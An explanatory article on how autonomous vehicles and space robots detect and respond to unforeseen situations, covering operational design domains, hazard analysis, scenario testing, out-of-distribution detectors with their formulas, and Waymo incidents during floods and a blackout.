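# How Self-Driving Cars and Space Robots Handle Unforeseen Circumstances, and How This Is Shown to Be Safe

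## Why robots meet situations nobody foresaw

Self-driving cars, delivery robots, planetary rovers and landers are autonomous systems, which sense, decide and act with little or no human supervision. Engineers prepare them for the situations they can list in advance, but no list is complete, and a machine that reacts wrongly to an unlisted situation can kill people or end a mission. Work on this problem draws on robotics, machine learning and safety engineering, and covers both how to design machines that cope with unforeseen situations and how to show that they cope well enough.

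*Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020), a position paper on the subject, opens with a still from television coverage of the 2011 tsunami in Japan. It shows motorists who have met the wave on the road making U-turns to get away. The paper suggests several reasons why they turned. Drivers at the front probably followed a general rule to get away from danger. Some may have heard a siren or an announcement. Others probably knew nothing of the wave and copied the cars that were suddenly coming back towards them.

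A driverless car would have needed a substitute for at least one of these. To act on what its cameras recorded, its software would have had to classify a moving front of water and debris as dangerous, probably without any training images of one. It would then have had to permit a U-turn where traffic rules might forbid it. To act on a warning, the car would have needed a link to the warning service and a rule for what to do next. To copy the other drivers, it would have had to treat their flight as a sign of danger ahead, as well as avoiding their cars.

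Operators can already act on official warnings. In December 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, paused its San Francisco service because of a National Weather Service flash-flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*.

On the Japanese coast, the railway company JR East replaced the damaged Kesennuma line with buses, which run partly on a dedicated road along the old track. Each bus carries a tsunami evacuation map, and the operators hold drills. After earthquakes in 2012 and 2016, the evacuations took a little over ten minutes, according to the Reconstruction Agency's *Conversion of JR Kesennuma and Ofunato lines to BRT*. Those buses had human drivers, but automated buses now run on part of the line. Tsunamis are still rare there, but whoever writes the automated buses' operating rules can plan for one, starting from the existing maps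 and drills.

### The basic terms

A novelty is an object, event, condition or combination of these that a robot's design and training data did not provide for, so the same thing may be novel to one robot and not to another. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a car entering deep water at speed. Many novelties are harmless. For example, an empty cardboard box of a kind no designer thought of may block a delivery robot's path without endangering anyone. Ice on a bend is one of many hazards that are already familiar.

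Engineers limit a system's exposure to both by defining its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to operate. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, includes weather, geography, time of day and road characteristics among those conditions. The Kesennuma buses have a narrow ODD. They drive themselves on 15.5 km of the dedicated road at up to about 60 km/h, according to the Tohoku District Transport Bureau's *気仙沼線ＢＲＴ 自動運転レベル４走行を実施* (2026). On the first stretch approved, the bus finds its position from magnetic markers placed every two metres in the road surface, and JR East planned to keep a person aboard, according to its *気仙沼線 BRT における自動運転バスレベル 4 の認可について* (2024).

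Even inside its ODD, a robot can meet out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the data its learned model was trained on. In a University of York review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) explain this with a traffic-sign detector for a car sold in Europe. Here W is everything the car could ever meet, C is the ODD, and M is the part of the ODD that the trained model covers.

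- A Chinese traffic sign lies outside C. The developers never meant the car to handle it.
- A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside C but may lie outside M. The car is where it should be and the data are too thin.
- A sign may also fall into a hole within M. The training images included it, but the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and the resulting model never learned that sign.

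Keeping the car in Europe avoids the Chinese sign, more images help with the rare one, and the hole in the model needs different training. The simplest way to enforce an ODD is to check location and weather, but that check would miss both European signs.

Inputs can also drift after training. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the probability of each label given an input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, a stop sign has the same label at night, but a model trained on daytime pictures receives images with different brightness and contrast. The machine itself can also cause the change. Hodge and colleagues give the examples of a blurred camera, a sensor mounting that has begun to vibrate, and a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that assumes Fahrenheit.

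When a system can no longer carry on as planned, it switches to a fallback. For a car, this is usually a manoeuvre that ends in a minimal risk condition, which the EU regulation defines as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". But a stopped car can still do harm. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on. Some blocked intersections and made the gridlock worse, and the company suspended service until the following evening, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). Stopping may have been sensible for each car individually, but many cars stopped at once.

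A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case for an automated bus might claim that the bus will stop short of any obstacle on its road, and support this with braking tests and sensor trials in rain. Regulators increasingly ask for safety cases. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems and built it around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation has not yet taken effect. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months.

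"Acceptably safe" needs a standard of comparison. Under the EU regulation, a risk is unreasonable when it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services within the ODD. The comparison covers overall risk, so it includes events that nobody has listed.

### Why no list of situations is complete

Marron and colleagues give five reasons designers cannot predict everything. People will invent new objects after the system goes on sale, and its owners may not install the updates that deal with them. Developers leave out some unlikely events to save time and money, trusting that a person nearby will help. A successful product ends up in places its developers never studied. There are more possible combinations than any testing tool can cover. Finally, attackers look for the weaknesses that developers missed.

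Thirty conditions that can each be present or absent, such as rain, a cyclist or a dirty lens, give 2³⁰ combinations, slightly more than a billion. Simulating each one once, at a million runs a day, would take almost three years, and a real street has many more than thirty variables. Most combinations are harmless or very similar to others, so nobody needs to test them all, but it is hard to know beforehand which ones matter.

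Rare events that share a cause also coincide more often than their separate frequencies suggest. If two unrelated faults each occur on one day in a thousand, both will occur on the same day about once in a million days. But the 2011 disaster both knocked out traffic signals and led large numbers of coastal residents to try to leave by car, and the roads jammed. A designer who had treated signal failure and mass evacuation as independent would have greatly underestimated the chance of meeting both at once.

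Only some of the five reasons are unavoidable. Nobody in 2020 could have described a vehicle that someone will invent in 2030, but a company that leaves out an unlikely event to save money can reverse that decision. Floods, power cuts and tsunamis are all well known, and much of what looks unforeseeable after an accident was foreseeable but missing from the design. The paper argues from examples and does not measure how often each reason applies, so it supports the claim that gaps will remain but does not show how large they are.

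The paper gives a definition that engineers can apply to software. An object, event or state is unexpected for a system that has no representation of that kind of thing, or that has one but cannot connect the thing to it at the time. The Chinese sign fits the first condition, and the rare European sign may well fit the second. Software that can record an object only as a member of a known class will mislabel an unknown object or drop it. The paper favors storing objects by their properties instead. A program might then treat an animal as dangerous because it crawls or has big teeth, even with no entry for the species.

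### Changes that last

*Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) discusses sudden changes that last, unlike a cardboard box in the road, which is a temporary problem. In Langley's example, an underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal water enters a different region, where unfamiliar kelp can foul its propellers, sonar reflections come back distorted, and strong currents push it off course. Near a volcanic vent, new chemical reactions degrade its batteries. Stopping and waiting will not help, because the old conditions will not return.

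As Langley defines the task, an agent starts with expertise that works in a certain range of environments. It then gets limited experience of an environment where unannounced changes have made it perform worse. It must work out when the changes happened and how to revise its expertise to restore acceptable performance.

He argues that the usual methods fall short. Hand-written knowledge and learning from large training sets both depend on an accurate model of the environment, and here the model is no longer accurate. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error, can need millions of runs, far more than a submarine with a fouled propeller can make. Starting from scratch would also discard knowledge that is still correct, since only part of the agent's world has changed.

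Langley expects agents to recover more easily from new kinds of object than from changes in how things interact or in what the agent itself can do. He also expects a global change, such as thicker water everywhere, to hurt performance more than a local one but to allow faster recovery, because every movement gives the agent data about it. These are hypotheses, and the paper reports no experiments. He proposes testing them in a simulator that introduces novelty at marked moments and plotting performance over time, which should show repeated drops and recoveries.

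The case for agents that rewrite their own models is strongest where people cannot step in. A robotaxi company can take its fleet off the road to install new software, but the operators of a vehicle deep under water or on another planet may not have time to do so. However, once an agent rewrites its model after deployment, it is no longer using the model that testers examined.

### Notice, interpret, respond, learn

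Langley divides his agent into parts that pursue goals, monitor for anomalies, diagnose their causes and repair the faulty knowledge. A moving vehicle may have to act before any repair is possible, so the immediate response is treated as a separate step. Handling a novel situation then takes four steps: notice, interpret, respond and learn.

Suppose the underwater vehicle keeps veering to the right. Noticing means detecting that its track differs from the expected one. Interpreting means working out the cause, such as a cross current or a misaligned propeller, which look alike at first but need different corrections. Responding means steering against the drift, or surfacing, before the vehicle hits something. Learning means updating the control software so the same current causes no trouble next time.

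Marron and colleagues suggest ways to carry out several of these steps, based on discussions with professionals and a student workshop. A robot can probe its surroundings to help interpret them. If a large object blocks its route, it can look up similar images, nudge the object gently, and then push it aside, go round it or call for help. It can do this only if its designers gave it suitable sensors and actuators, perhaps more than its ordinary job requires. A robot should also check its own state. A robot from MIT fell at a 2015 competition while stepping out of a vehicle that, they believe, was still moving. Checking for that motion might have prevented the fall.

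One proposal is to have robots respond to unforeseen situations by following general rules, such as "When sensing danger, get away" and "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Separate definitions specify what counts as danger and what getting away means for each machine. Getting away could mean making a U-turn on a city street or shifting into reverse in a factory.

A robot can detect a hazard and still respond wrongly, as a Waymo recall shows. On 20 April 2026 an unoccupied car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross but drove on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. The car's interpretation was at least partly right, but its response was wrong. Slowing down fits the general rule for confusing situations,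 but the rule for danger would have kept the car out of the water. Such rules are useful only when the software picks the right one, which is hard in an unfamiliar situation.

On the same day, Waymo barred its cars from operating at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. This interim remedy narrowed the conditions in which the cars could drive (their ODD) but did not make the cars better at judging water. In November 2026, several Waymo cars stalled in traffic as San Francisco's streets flooded (Slashdot, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*, 2026).

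### Four machines compared

How much of this a machine must do alone depends on how long it can wait. The figures below are typical, and individual designs differ.

| Machine | Time to react | Is stopping safe? | Delay before human help | Can people repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Milliseconds to brake or steer, seconds to choose a lane | Usually, but not in the path of a flood or on a railway crossing | Seconds to minutes for remote advice, longer for someone on site | Yes, in a depot |
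| Hospital delivery robot | About a second at walking pace | Nearly always, unless it blocks a door or corridor | Minutes or less, since staff are nearby | Yes, on site |
| Mars rover | Often minutes or hours, less if a wheel slips | Usually, while it has power and stays warm | 3 to 22 minutes for a signal each way, often hours in practice | Only through software |
| Mars lander during descent | Fractions of a second to seconds | No | Too long: the descent takes about seven minutes | No |

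The hospital robot can reasonably leave unlikely events to the people nearby, because it can stop at once and a nurse can move it. A car can't rely on people as much. A remote operator may be able to advise it, but the EU regulation does not allow the operator to drive it, so the car must still carry out every manoeuvre itself.

The same signal delay limits a lander much more than a rover on the same planet. A rover that meets a strange rock can stop, send pictures, and wait a day while engineers decide what to do. A lander that gets strange readings on the way down has only the responses that engineers loaded before it entered the atmosphere. By the time engineers receive the first sign of trouble, the lander has usually landed or crashed.

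## Defining where the system may operate and searching for what the design missed

An ODD is useful only if its authors write it precisely enough for other people to test against. The UN's draft regulation on driverless systems requires manufacturers to state geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The standard ISO 34503 groups such conditions into scenery (roads, junctions, lane markings), environmental conditions (rain, fog, wind) and dynamic elements (other road users). A short ODD for an imaginary city robotaxi might look like this:

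| Condition | Allowed | Excluded | What the car or its operator must recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Streets inside a mapped area | Motorways, unpaved roads | A detour that leads out of the area |
| Speed limit | Up to 35 mph | Anything higher | A new sign that differs from the map |
| Rain | Up to 7.6 mm an hour | Heavier rain, standing water | Rain that gets heavier during a trip |
| Signals | Working signals | Dark signals | A dead lamp, as opposed to one behind a truck |
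| Construction | Marked lane closures | Workers directing traffic by hand | A person with a flag, in uniform or not |

Developers do not have to make the car drive in an excluded condition, but someone or something must recognise when that condition occurs. The rain limit is of little use if the car cannot tell 7 mm an hour from 9. A dispatcher can check the forecast before a trip, but when a traffic light just ahead goes out, the car has to notice by itself and reach a minimal risk condition without blocking the junction. Developers therefore need to test scenarios on both sides of the boundary, as Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) point out in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*

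A vehicle will meet some excluded conditions far more often than others. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains that ISO 34503 uses "target operational domain" for the conditions a vehicle will face and "ODD" for those it can handle. In a city with frequent power cuts, dark traffic signals are part of the robotaxi's target operational domain even though its ODD excludes them.

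Software can check an ODD that is written as code. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) uses Pkl, a configuration language from Apple, for this. Its template accepts only lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 metres. It has no default for driving on the left or right, so whoever writes the ODD has to choose.

Their ODD is restrictive, so it includes only the conditions it lists, whereas a permissive ODD includes everything except what it rules out. If nobody thought of a street full of floating furniture, it would be outside a restrictive ODD and inside a permissive one, but the car has to recognise the problem in both cases.

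Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), filed in California, is close to permissive. It covers all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog, and excludes widespread snow or ice on the road. It has no entry for traffic signals, construction or floodwater, although Waymo may restrict its cars in certain weather or around certain road features. Mercedes-Benz had a much narrower ODD, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025). Its cars could drive themselves on certain freeways and highways during the day at up to 40 mph, but not in floods, snowstorms or heavy smoke, dust or fog.

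An ODD also does not specify what the car should do in the conditions it allows. An entry for lane closures, for example, does not specify how the car should merge. To help fill this gap, *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) lists 21 behaviours that a vehicle should demonstrate on highways, on urban streets and in hubs.

### Known and unknown scenarios

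Developers next look for scenarios that their design handles badly. The standard ISO 21448 addresses harm from a system in which nothing has broken, a topic called the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that the underlying weakness is either an incomplete requirement or a technical limitation, and that the circumstance that exposes it is called a triggering condition. Low sun, for example, is a triggering condition when it hides a traffic light from a working camera.

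Under the standard, every scenario belongs to one of four areas. The examples here are invented.

| Area | Example | What developers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Known, not hazardous | The car stops at a dark signal on an empty street, then crosses | Test it again after software changes |
| 2. Known, hazardous | A driver on the cross street does not notice that the signal is dead | Change the software, the sensors or the ODD |
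| 3. Unknown, hazardous | A reflection makes the dead lamp look green, and nobody has discovered this | Search for it |
| 4. Unknown, not hazardous | A bird has nested on the signal, and the car would drive correctly anyway | Nothing, unless the search turns it up |

Discovering the reflection moves it from area 3 to area 2. It moves to area 1 once tests confirm that a fix works. Scenarios can also become hazardous again. Developers may have to reopen their risk evaluation when traffic rules or other assumptions change (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024, *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*).

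The size of an area reflects the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One common scenario that kills people can matter more than a thousand rare ones that cause only minor damage. Discovering many scenarios therefore does not show that little risk remains, and developers have to estimate the remaining risk separately.

### Hazard analysis

The search can begin before any software exists. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give instructions for System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that looks for unsafe interactions between parts as well as broken parts. Here is one pass for a car that proceeds at a dark traffic signal:

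1. **Define losses and hazards.** The loss is death or injury. The hazard is that the car and crossing traffic are in the junction together.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The driving software commands the motor, brakes and steering, and receives feedback from cameras, lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) and a map. A remote assistant may confirm that the car can go.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** The software might command "proceed" while a crossing car is entering, or too late, after a safe gap has closed. It might cancel the command too soon and leave the car in the middle. It might never give the command, so that the car blocks an ambulance. This last case sends the analysts back to step 1 to add blocked roads as a hazard.
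4. **Find loss scenarios.** For each unsafe action, the analysts ask why it would happen.

The software might tell the car to proceed while a crossing car is entering the intersection. To explain such a command, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) has analysts first suppose that the feedback was correct. In that case, the cameras would have shown both the dark signal and the other car, but the software assumed that every driver treats a dark signal as a four-way stop. Analysts then suppose that the feedback was inadequate, perhaps because a truck hid the other car. They also consider correct commands that the car carries out wrongly. They turn these explanations into requirements. For example, the car must see crossing vehicles slow down before it enters, and it must treat a signal as dead if the map shows one there and no lamp is lit.

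Waymo designs its cars to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but the cars sometimes ask a human assistant for confirmation, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). On the Saturday of the San Francisco blackout, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. So many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. In STPA terms, the control action "proceed" came too late, although no part of the car had broken. Analysts who modeled only one car and one assistant would probably have missed this, because the queue forms only when a fleet shares the assistants.

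Thomas applies the same reasoning to NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. As the lander's legs deployed, sensors in the footpads registered the vibration. The computer took this for touchdown and shut off the engines in mid-air, and the lander hit the ground at about 50 mph. Every part worked as specified. Thomas blames a missing software requirement. The safety assessment didn't catch the omission because it relied on methods for finding failed components.

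He reports that his formal version of the method often catches unknown flaws but takes longer to teach. STPA can also produce a great many loss scenarios, and its results depend heavily on how well the analysts identify unsafe control actions in step 3, according to the German-language *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024). The analysts can miss a physical quirk, such as the green reflection, if none of them knows it can happen.

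### Road logs, variation and adversarial search

Road logs can supply events that nobody in the room imagined. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, give every vehicle in a recording one lengthwise and one sideways action at each moment, such as "brake" and "change lane". A program can then find every case in which a car cuts in and brakes. The labels alone don't show how dangerous each case was, so the researchers also fit a curve to each action, for example

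P(t) = a₀t⁵ + a₁t⁴ + a₂t³ + a₃t² + a₄t + a₅,

where t is time and P gives the vehicle's position along or across the lane. Six numbers then describe the movement well enough for a simulator to replay it.

Driving logs contain only events that the fleet has encountered. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver by February 2026. If a type of event occurs independently and on average once every 200 million miles, the chance that it never appears in that distance is e⁻¹, or about 37 percent. A search of the logs for predefined patterns will also miss events that fit none of them.

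Scenario variation starts with a situation and changes its details. Birkemeyer and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h. Whole-number speeds alone give 41 × 5 = 205 tests. With more variables, there are soon too many tests to run, so testers have to sample and may skip a narrow range in which the car fails. They will also never find a failure that depends on something they did not vary, such as the pedestrian's costume.

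Adversarial search uses the results of each test to choose the next. Testers define a score for danger, such as how little free road the car has left. A program runs a scenario, changes the other vehicles' movements, keeps the changes that raise the score, and repeats. This can find a dangerous combination of movements in far fewer runs than a blind search. But it finds only the kind of danger that the score measures, and it can create traffic that real drivers would not. It also doesn't show how often a failure would occur on real roads.

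Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed 159 papers from before 2023 and concluded that no existing technique produced scenarios that met the SOTIF standard's requirements. Methods based on logs or optimisation focused more on moving objects, such as vehicles and pedestrians, than on roads, signs, construction sites and weather, although an unlit traffic signal or a closed lane can be just as dangerous.

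### Generated scenes

Newer simulators can create scenes that no fleet has recorded. The World Model that Waymo announced in February 2026 builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos to generate interactive 3D environments. Further training enabled it to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change how the simulated car drives, rearrange the road and traffic, or describe a scene in words. They can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, an elephant, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

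Some other simulators reconstruct a recorded drive in 3D. Waymo says their images break down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because the recording doesn't include the views from there. It also says that most simulation models learn only from their developers' own road data, so they have little basis for simulating a tornado. The announcement gives no measurements for these comparisons.

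It also includes no test of whether the car behaves the same way in a generated rare event as in a real one. A simulated flood might look right but have the wrong lidar reflections, or the wrong water depth for predicting whether the car would stall. In April 2026, two months after Waymo showed its simulated flooded cul-de-sac, one of its cars drove into real floodwater. The accident shows that a company can simulate a hazard and still have cars that handle it badly, though we can't tell whether the simulation was wrong because Waymo has not reported how its software behaved in it.

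A fair test of the simulator would recreate the moments before real incidents that it was not trained on, run the same software version the real car was using, and check whether the simulated car did what the real one had done. Near misses and hard braking would provide many cases to compare. Tornadoes and elephants would provide almost none, so developers would have to assume that the simulator's accuracy on common events carries over to these rare ones.

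The UN draft requires manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible, according to Sidley. A June 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require them to document each tool's scope and limitations.

### Why a narrow ODD still leaves surprises

Narrowing the ODD makes all of these searches easier. If a developer can rule out ten of the thirty yes-or-no conditions in the earlier example, the number of combinations falls from about a billion to about a million. But an ODD cannot control what happens once a trip has begun. Even on an approved street in dry weather, a power cut can turn off every traffic signal. A tsunami could reach the Kesennuma buses despite their narrow ODD.

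Skoglund and colleagues note that developers defining an ODD often leave out a long tail of improbable situations because these seem to add little risk. That judgement depends on how improbable the situations are, and developers have the least data about the rarest ones.

An ODD can also omit a difference that matters. For example, two cities might match on every listed condition while their drivers respond differently to traffic lights that are out. Draft UN guidance recorded by GlobalAutoRegs might let a manufacturer enter a new area without changing the ODD if the area falls within the existing limits and the manufacturer has considered local conditions. The manufacturer would have to amend the safety case if the traffic laws or driving habits there differ from those the system has shown it can handle.

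Planetary missions have to set limits for places that nobody has sampled. Before a Mars landing, engineers study orbital photographs, measure slopes and count boulders by their shadows. They estimate the number of smaller rocks from the number of larger ones. They also model atmospheric density and wind using orbital measurements and data from earlier landings, then simulate thousands of descents with values drawn from across the plausible range. They enforce these limits mainly by choosing a suitable landing site and building margins into the design.

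Photographs from orbit show much less about the soil below the surface. NASA's InSight lander carried a probe that was supposed to hammer itself several metres into the ground. The soil gave it too little friction, and NASA gave up in January 2021 with the probe barely buried. The landing had gone well, since it depended mostly on slopes and rocks that were visible in the photographs.

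## Noticing that a situation is unfamiliar

Unforeseen situations still occur inside a narrow ODD, so a machine has to detect them while it operates. Engineers give it runtime monitors, which check whether inputs, outputs and assumptions are still acceptable. A monitor for a learned model usually computes a score for each image, object, pixel or lidar point and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

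Hodge and colleagues distinguish monitors built into the model from monitors wrapped around it. A built-in monitor is fast because it reuses the model's calculations, but a flaw in the model can also make the monitor unreliable. A wrapper is a second algorithm that checks the model from outside. It is more independent, but it takes extra computing time and often works with only one model.

### How the main detectors work

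The simplest detectors use the model's confidence. A classifier gives each class c a raw score z, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_j)

The detector raises an alarm if the highest probability is low. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Open-world Machine Learning*, describe this as the baseline method. Its weakness is that the probabilities always add up to one, even for an object that belongs to none of the classes. The energy score avoids that step by using only the denominator:

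E = −ln Σ exp(z_j)

Higher energy suggests a less familiar input. In this invented example, a network knows three classes and meets a car and then a wardrobe that has fallen off a truck:

| Object | Logit for car | Logit for cyclist | Logit for pedestrian | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 6 | 2 | 1 | 97.6% (car) | −6.0 |
| Wardrobe | 2 | −2 | −3 | 97.6% (car) | −2.0 |

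Each of the wardrobe's logits is four lower than the car's, so softmax gives both objects the same probabilities. An energy threshold of −4 would flag the wardrobe. But the threshold works only if the network gives unfamiliar objects low logits, and ordinary training does not ensure this.

Other detectors measure distance in feature space. The inner layers of a network turn an image into a list of numbers, its features h. Engineers run the training images through the network and compute the mean features μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features normally vary. For each new input, the monitor computes the Mahalanobis distance to every class:

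D_c = √((h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c))

The method raises an alarm if the smallest distance is too large. The matrix makes a deviation count for more in a feature that varies little. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 gives a distance of 5 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The method assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. Measuring the distance to the nearest training examples avoids that assumption, as Zhu and colleagues note, but the car then has to store and search those examples.

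An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately, often on the same data but from different starting weights. One measure of their disagreement is

I = H(p̄) − average of H(p_m), where H(p) = −Σ p ln p.

Here p_m is the answer of network m, and p̄ is the average answer. If every network gives a car and a cyclist equal odds, I is zero, because the picture is ambiguous but the networks' answers match. I is high when half the networks give a car nearly all the probability and the other half give it to a cyclist. Five networks need about five times as much computing as one, and networks trained on the same pictures can all make the same mistake. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles insufficient for most safety-critical monitoring during operation.

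Reconstruction detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The monitor compares the n pixels of the original, x, with those of the copy, x̂:

error = (1/n) Σ (x_i − x̂_i)²

An autoencoder trained only on images of ordinary streets should reconstruct an image of a kangaroo poorly, which is a sign that the kangaroo is unfamiliar. It may still reconstruct a plain white box well, because the box is simple, and so fail to flag it. The method is also less accurate for inputs near the edge of the training data.

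A monitor can also compare sensors. Suppose the camera software places an obstacle 30 metres ahead, the lidar places it at 42 metres, and the difference between the two measurements normally has a standard deviation of 3 metres. The disagreement is 12/3 = 4 standard deviations, which would justify an alarm. This check can detect a faulty sensor as well as a strange object. It fails when heavy rain causes the same error in both sensors, or when both measure an object correctly and the software misinterprets it.

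Direct checks of the ODD don't require machine learning. The imaginary robotaxi described earlier would raise an alarm if it left the mapped area, if the rain exceeded its limit, or if a traffic signal was dark. Such rules run quickly and are easy to explain, but they cover only conditions that someone listed.

Each of these checks uses input from a single moment, so it can miss slow drift, such as a camera lens getting a little dirtier every week. To find drift, engineers compare a batch of recent inputs with the training data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the two cumulative distributions of a measurement such as brightness and finds the largest gap between them.

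### Setting the threshold

Lowering a detector's threshold reduces missed detections but causes more false alarms. Hodge and colleagues recommend writing the requirement as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

Conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold with a guaranteed limit on the false-alarm rate. Engineers compute scores for n ordinary inputs that they kept out of training and sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate of at most α, they set the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 inputs and α = 1 percent, the threshold is the 990th score. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 inputs.

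The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the new input and the calibration inputs is equally likely. An ordinary street on the first snowy day breaks that assumption if the calibration data contain no snow, and the false alarm rate may then far exceed α. Video frames from a single drive break it too, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

The method also doesn't guarantee that a novel hazard will be caught, because the calibration data contain no such hazards. A related method, conformal prediction, produces a set of labels that includes the correct one with, say, 95 percent probability. But if the object belongs to a class the model has never learned, the set can't include the correct label.

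### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a car meets one novel hazard every 10,000 miles, drives at 30 mph and runs its detector ten times a second. The car takes about 333 hours to cover that distance, so the detector makes about 12 million checks. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, it raises about 1,200 false alarms, or one every 17 minutes, for one real hazard. A car that braked hard each time would annoy its passengers and might cause rear-end collisions.

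If the errors are independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row is one in a trillion. Requiring three alarms in a row would then reduce false alarms to about one every 830 million miles.

Real errors are correlated. A reflection that causes one false alarm will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. Suppose each false alarm has a 90 percent chance of recurring at the next check. The 1,200 false alarms then form about 120 runs, averaging ten checks each. About 97 last at least three checks, so the rule removes only about a fifth of the runs.

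Requiring three detections in a row also delays real alarms. If the detector has a 50% chance of detecting a hazard on each check, independently of the others, it needs 14 checks on average to detect it three times in a row. That takes 1.4 seconds, during which the car travels about 19 metres. Combining detectors that fail for different reasons may help more. The reflection that causes an error in a camera-based detector may not affect one that uses lidar, although rain could affect both.

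### Results on road benchmarks

Researchers usually report three measures for these detectors:

- AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar pixel gets a higher novelty score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 50 percent.
- Average precision (AP) is the share of flagged pixels that really are unfamiliar, averaged over many thresholds.
- FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels that the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones.

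On photographs, the best detectors now score well. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, argue that earlier detectors look for odd textures and so miss ordinary objects in the wrong place, such as a rubbish bin in a driving lane. To train their own detector, they moved objects within street photographs onto the road and removed implausible results by hand, which left more than 6,000 images. They compared it with many others, including PixOOD:

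| Benchmark | LARAD: AP | LARAD: FPR95 | PixOOD: AP | PixOOD: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 96.59% | 2.51% | 68.88% | 54.33% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 90.61% | 0.07% | 88.90% | 0.30% |
| RoadAnomaly | 94.13% | 3.96% | 96.39% | 4.30% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 77.81% | 11.58% | 93.55% | 0.54% |

Neither detector is best everywhere. LARAD relies on the layout of the scene, which Mu and colleagues say makes it less sensitive to the very small objects in Lost & Found.

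Small differences in these rankings mean little. RoadAnomaly has only 60 images, according to *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025). That paper reports an AP of 95.21 percent on RoadAnomaly for a third detector, OoDDINO, while Mu and colleagues report 87.13 percent. These two figures differ by more than the scores of LARAD and PixOOD do.

Lidar results are much worse. For *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded 12,661 lidar frames in sun, cloud, rain, snow and darkness. They placed objects such as ladders, office chairs and shopping carts on or beside the road, and also recorded some they came across by chance. They trained the detectors only on 19 ordinary classes and tested them in places the training drives had not visited.

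To catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar points, the detector with the best FPR95 also flagged 32.66 percent of the ordinary ones. A different detector had the highest average precision (AP), 12.57 percent, but its FPR95 was 100 percent. Yan and colleagues also fixed each threshold on one set of scenes and applied it to another, as a developer would have to do. Only about 1 percent of the points marked as unfamiliar by either the best detector or the human annotators were marked by both.

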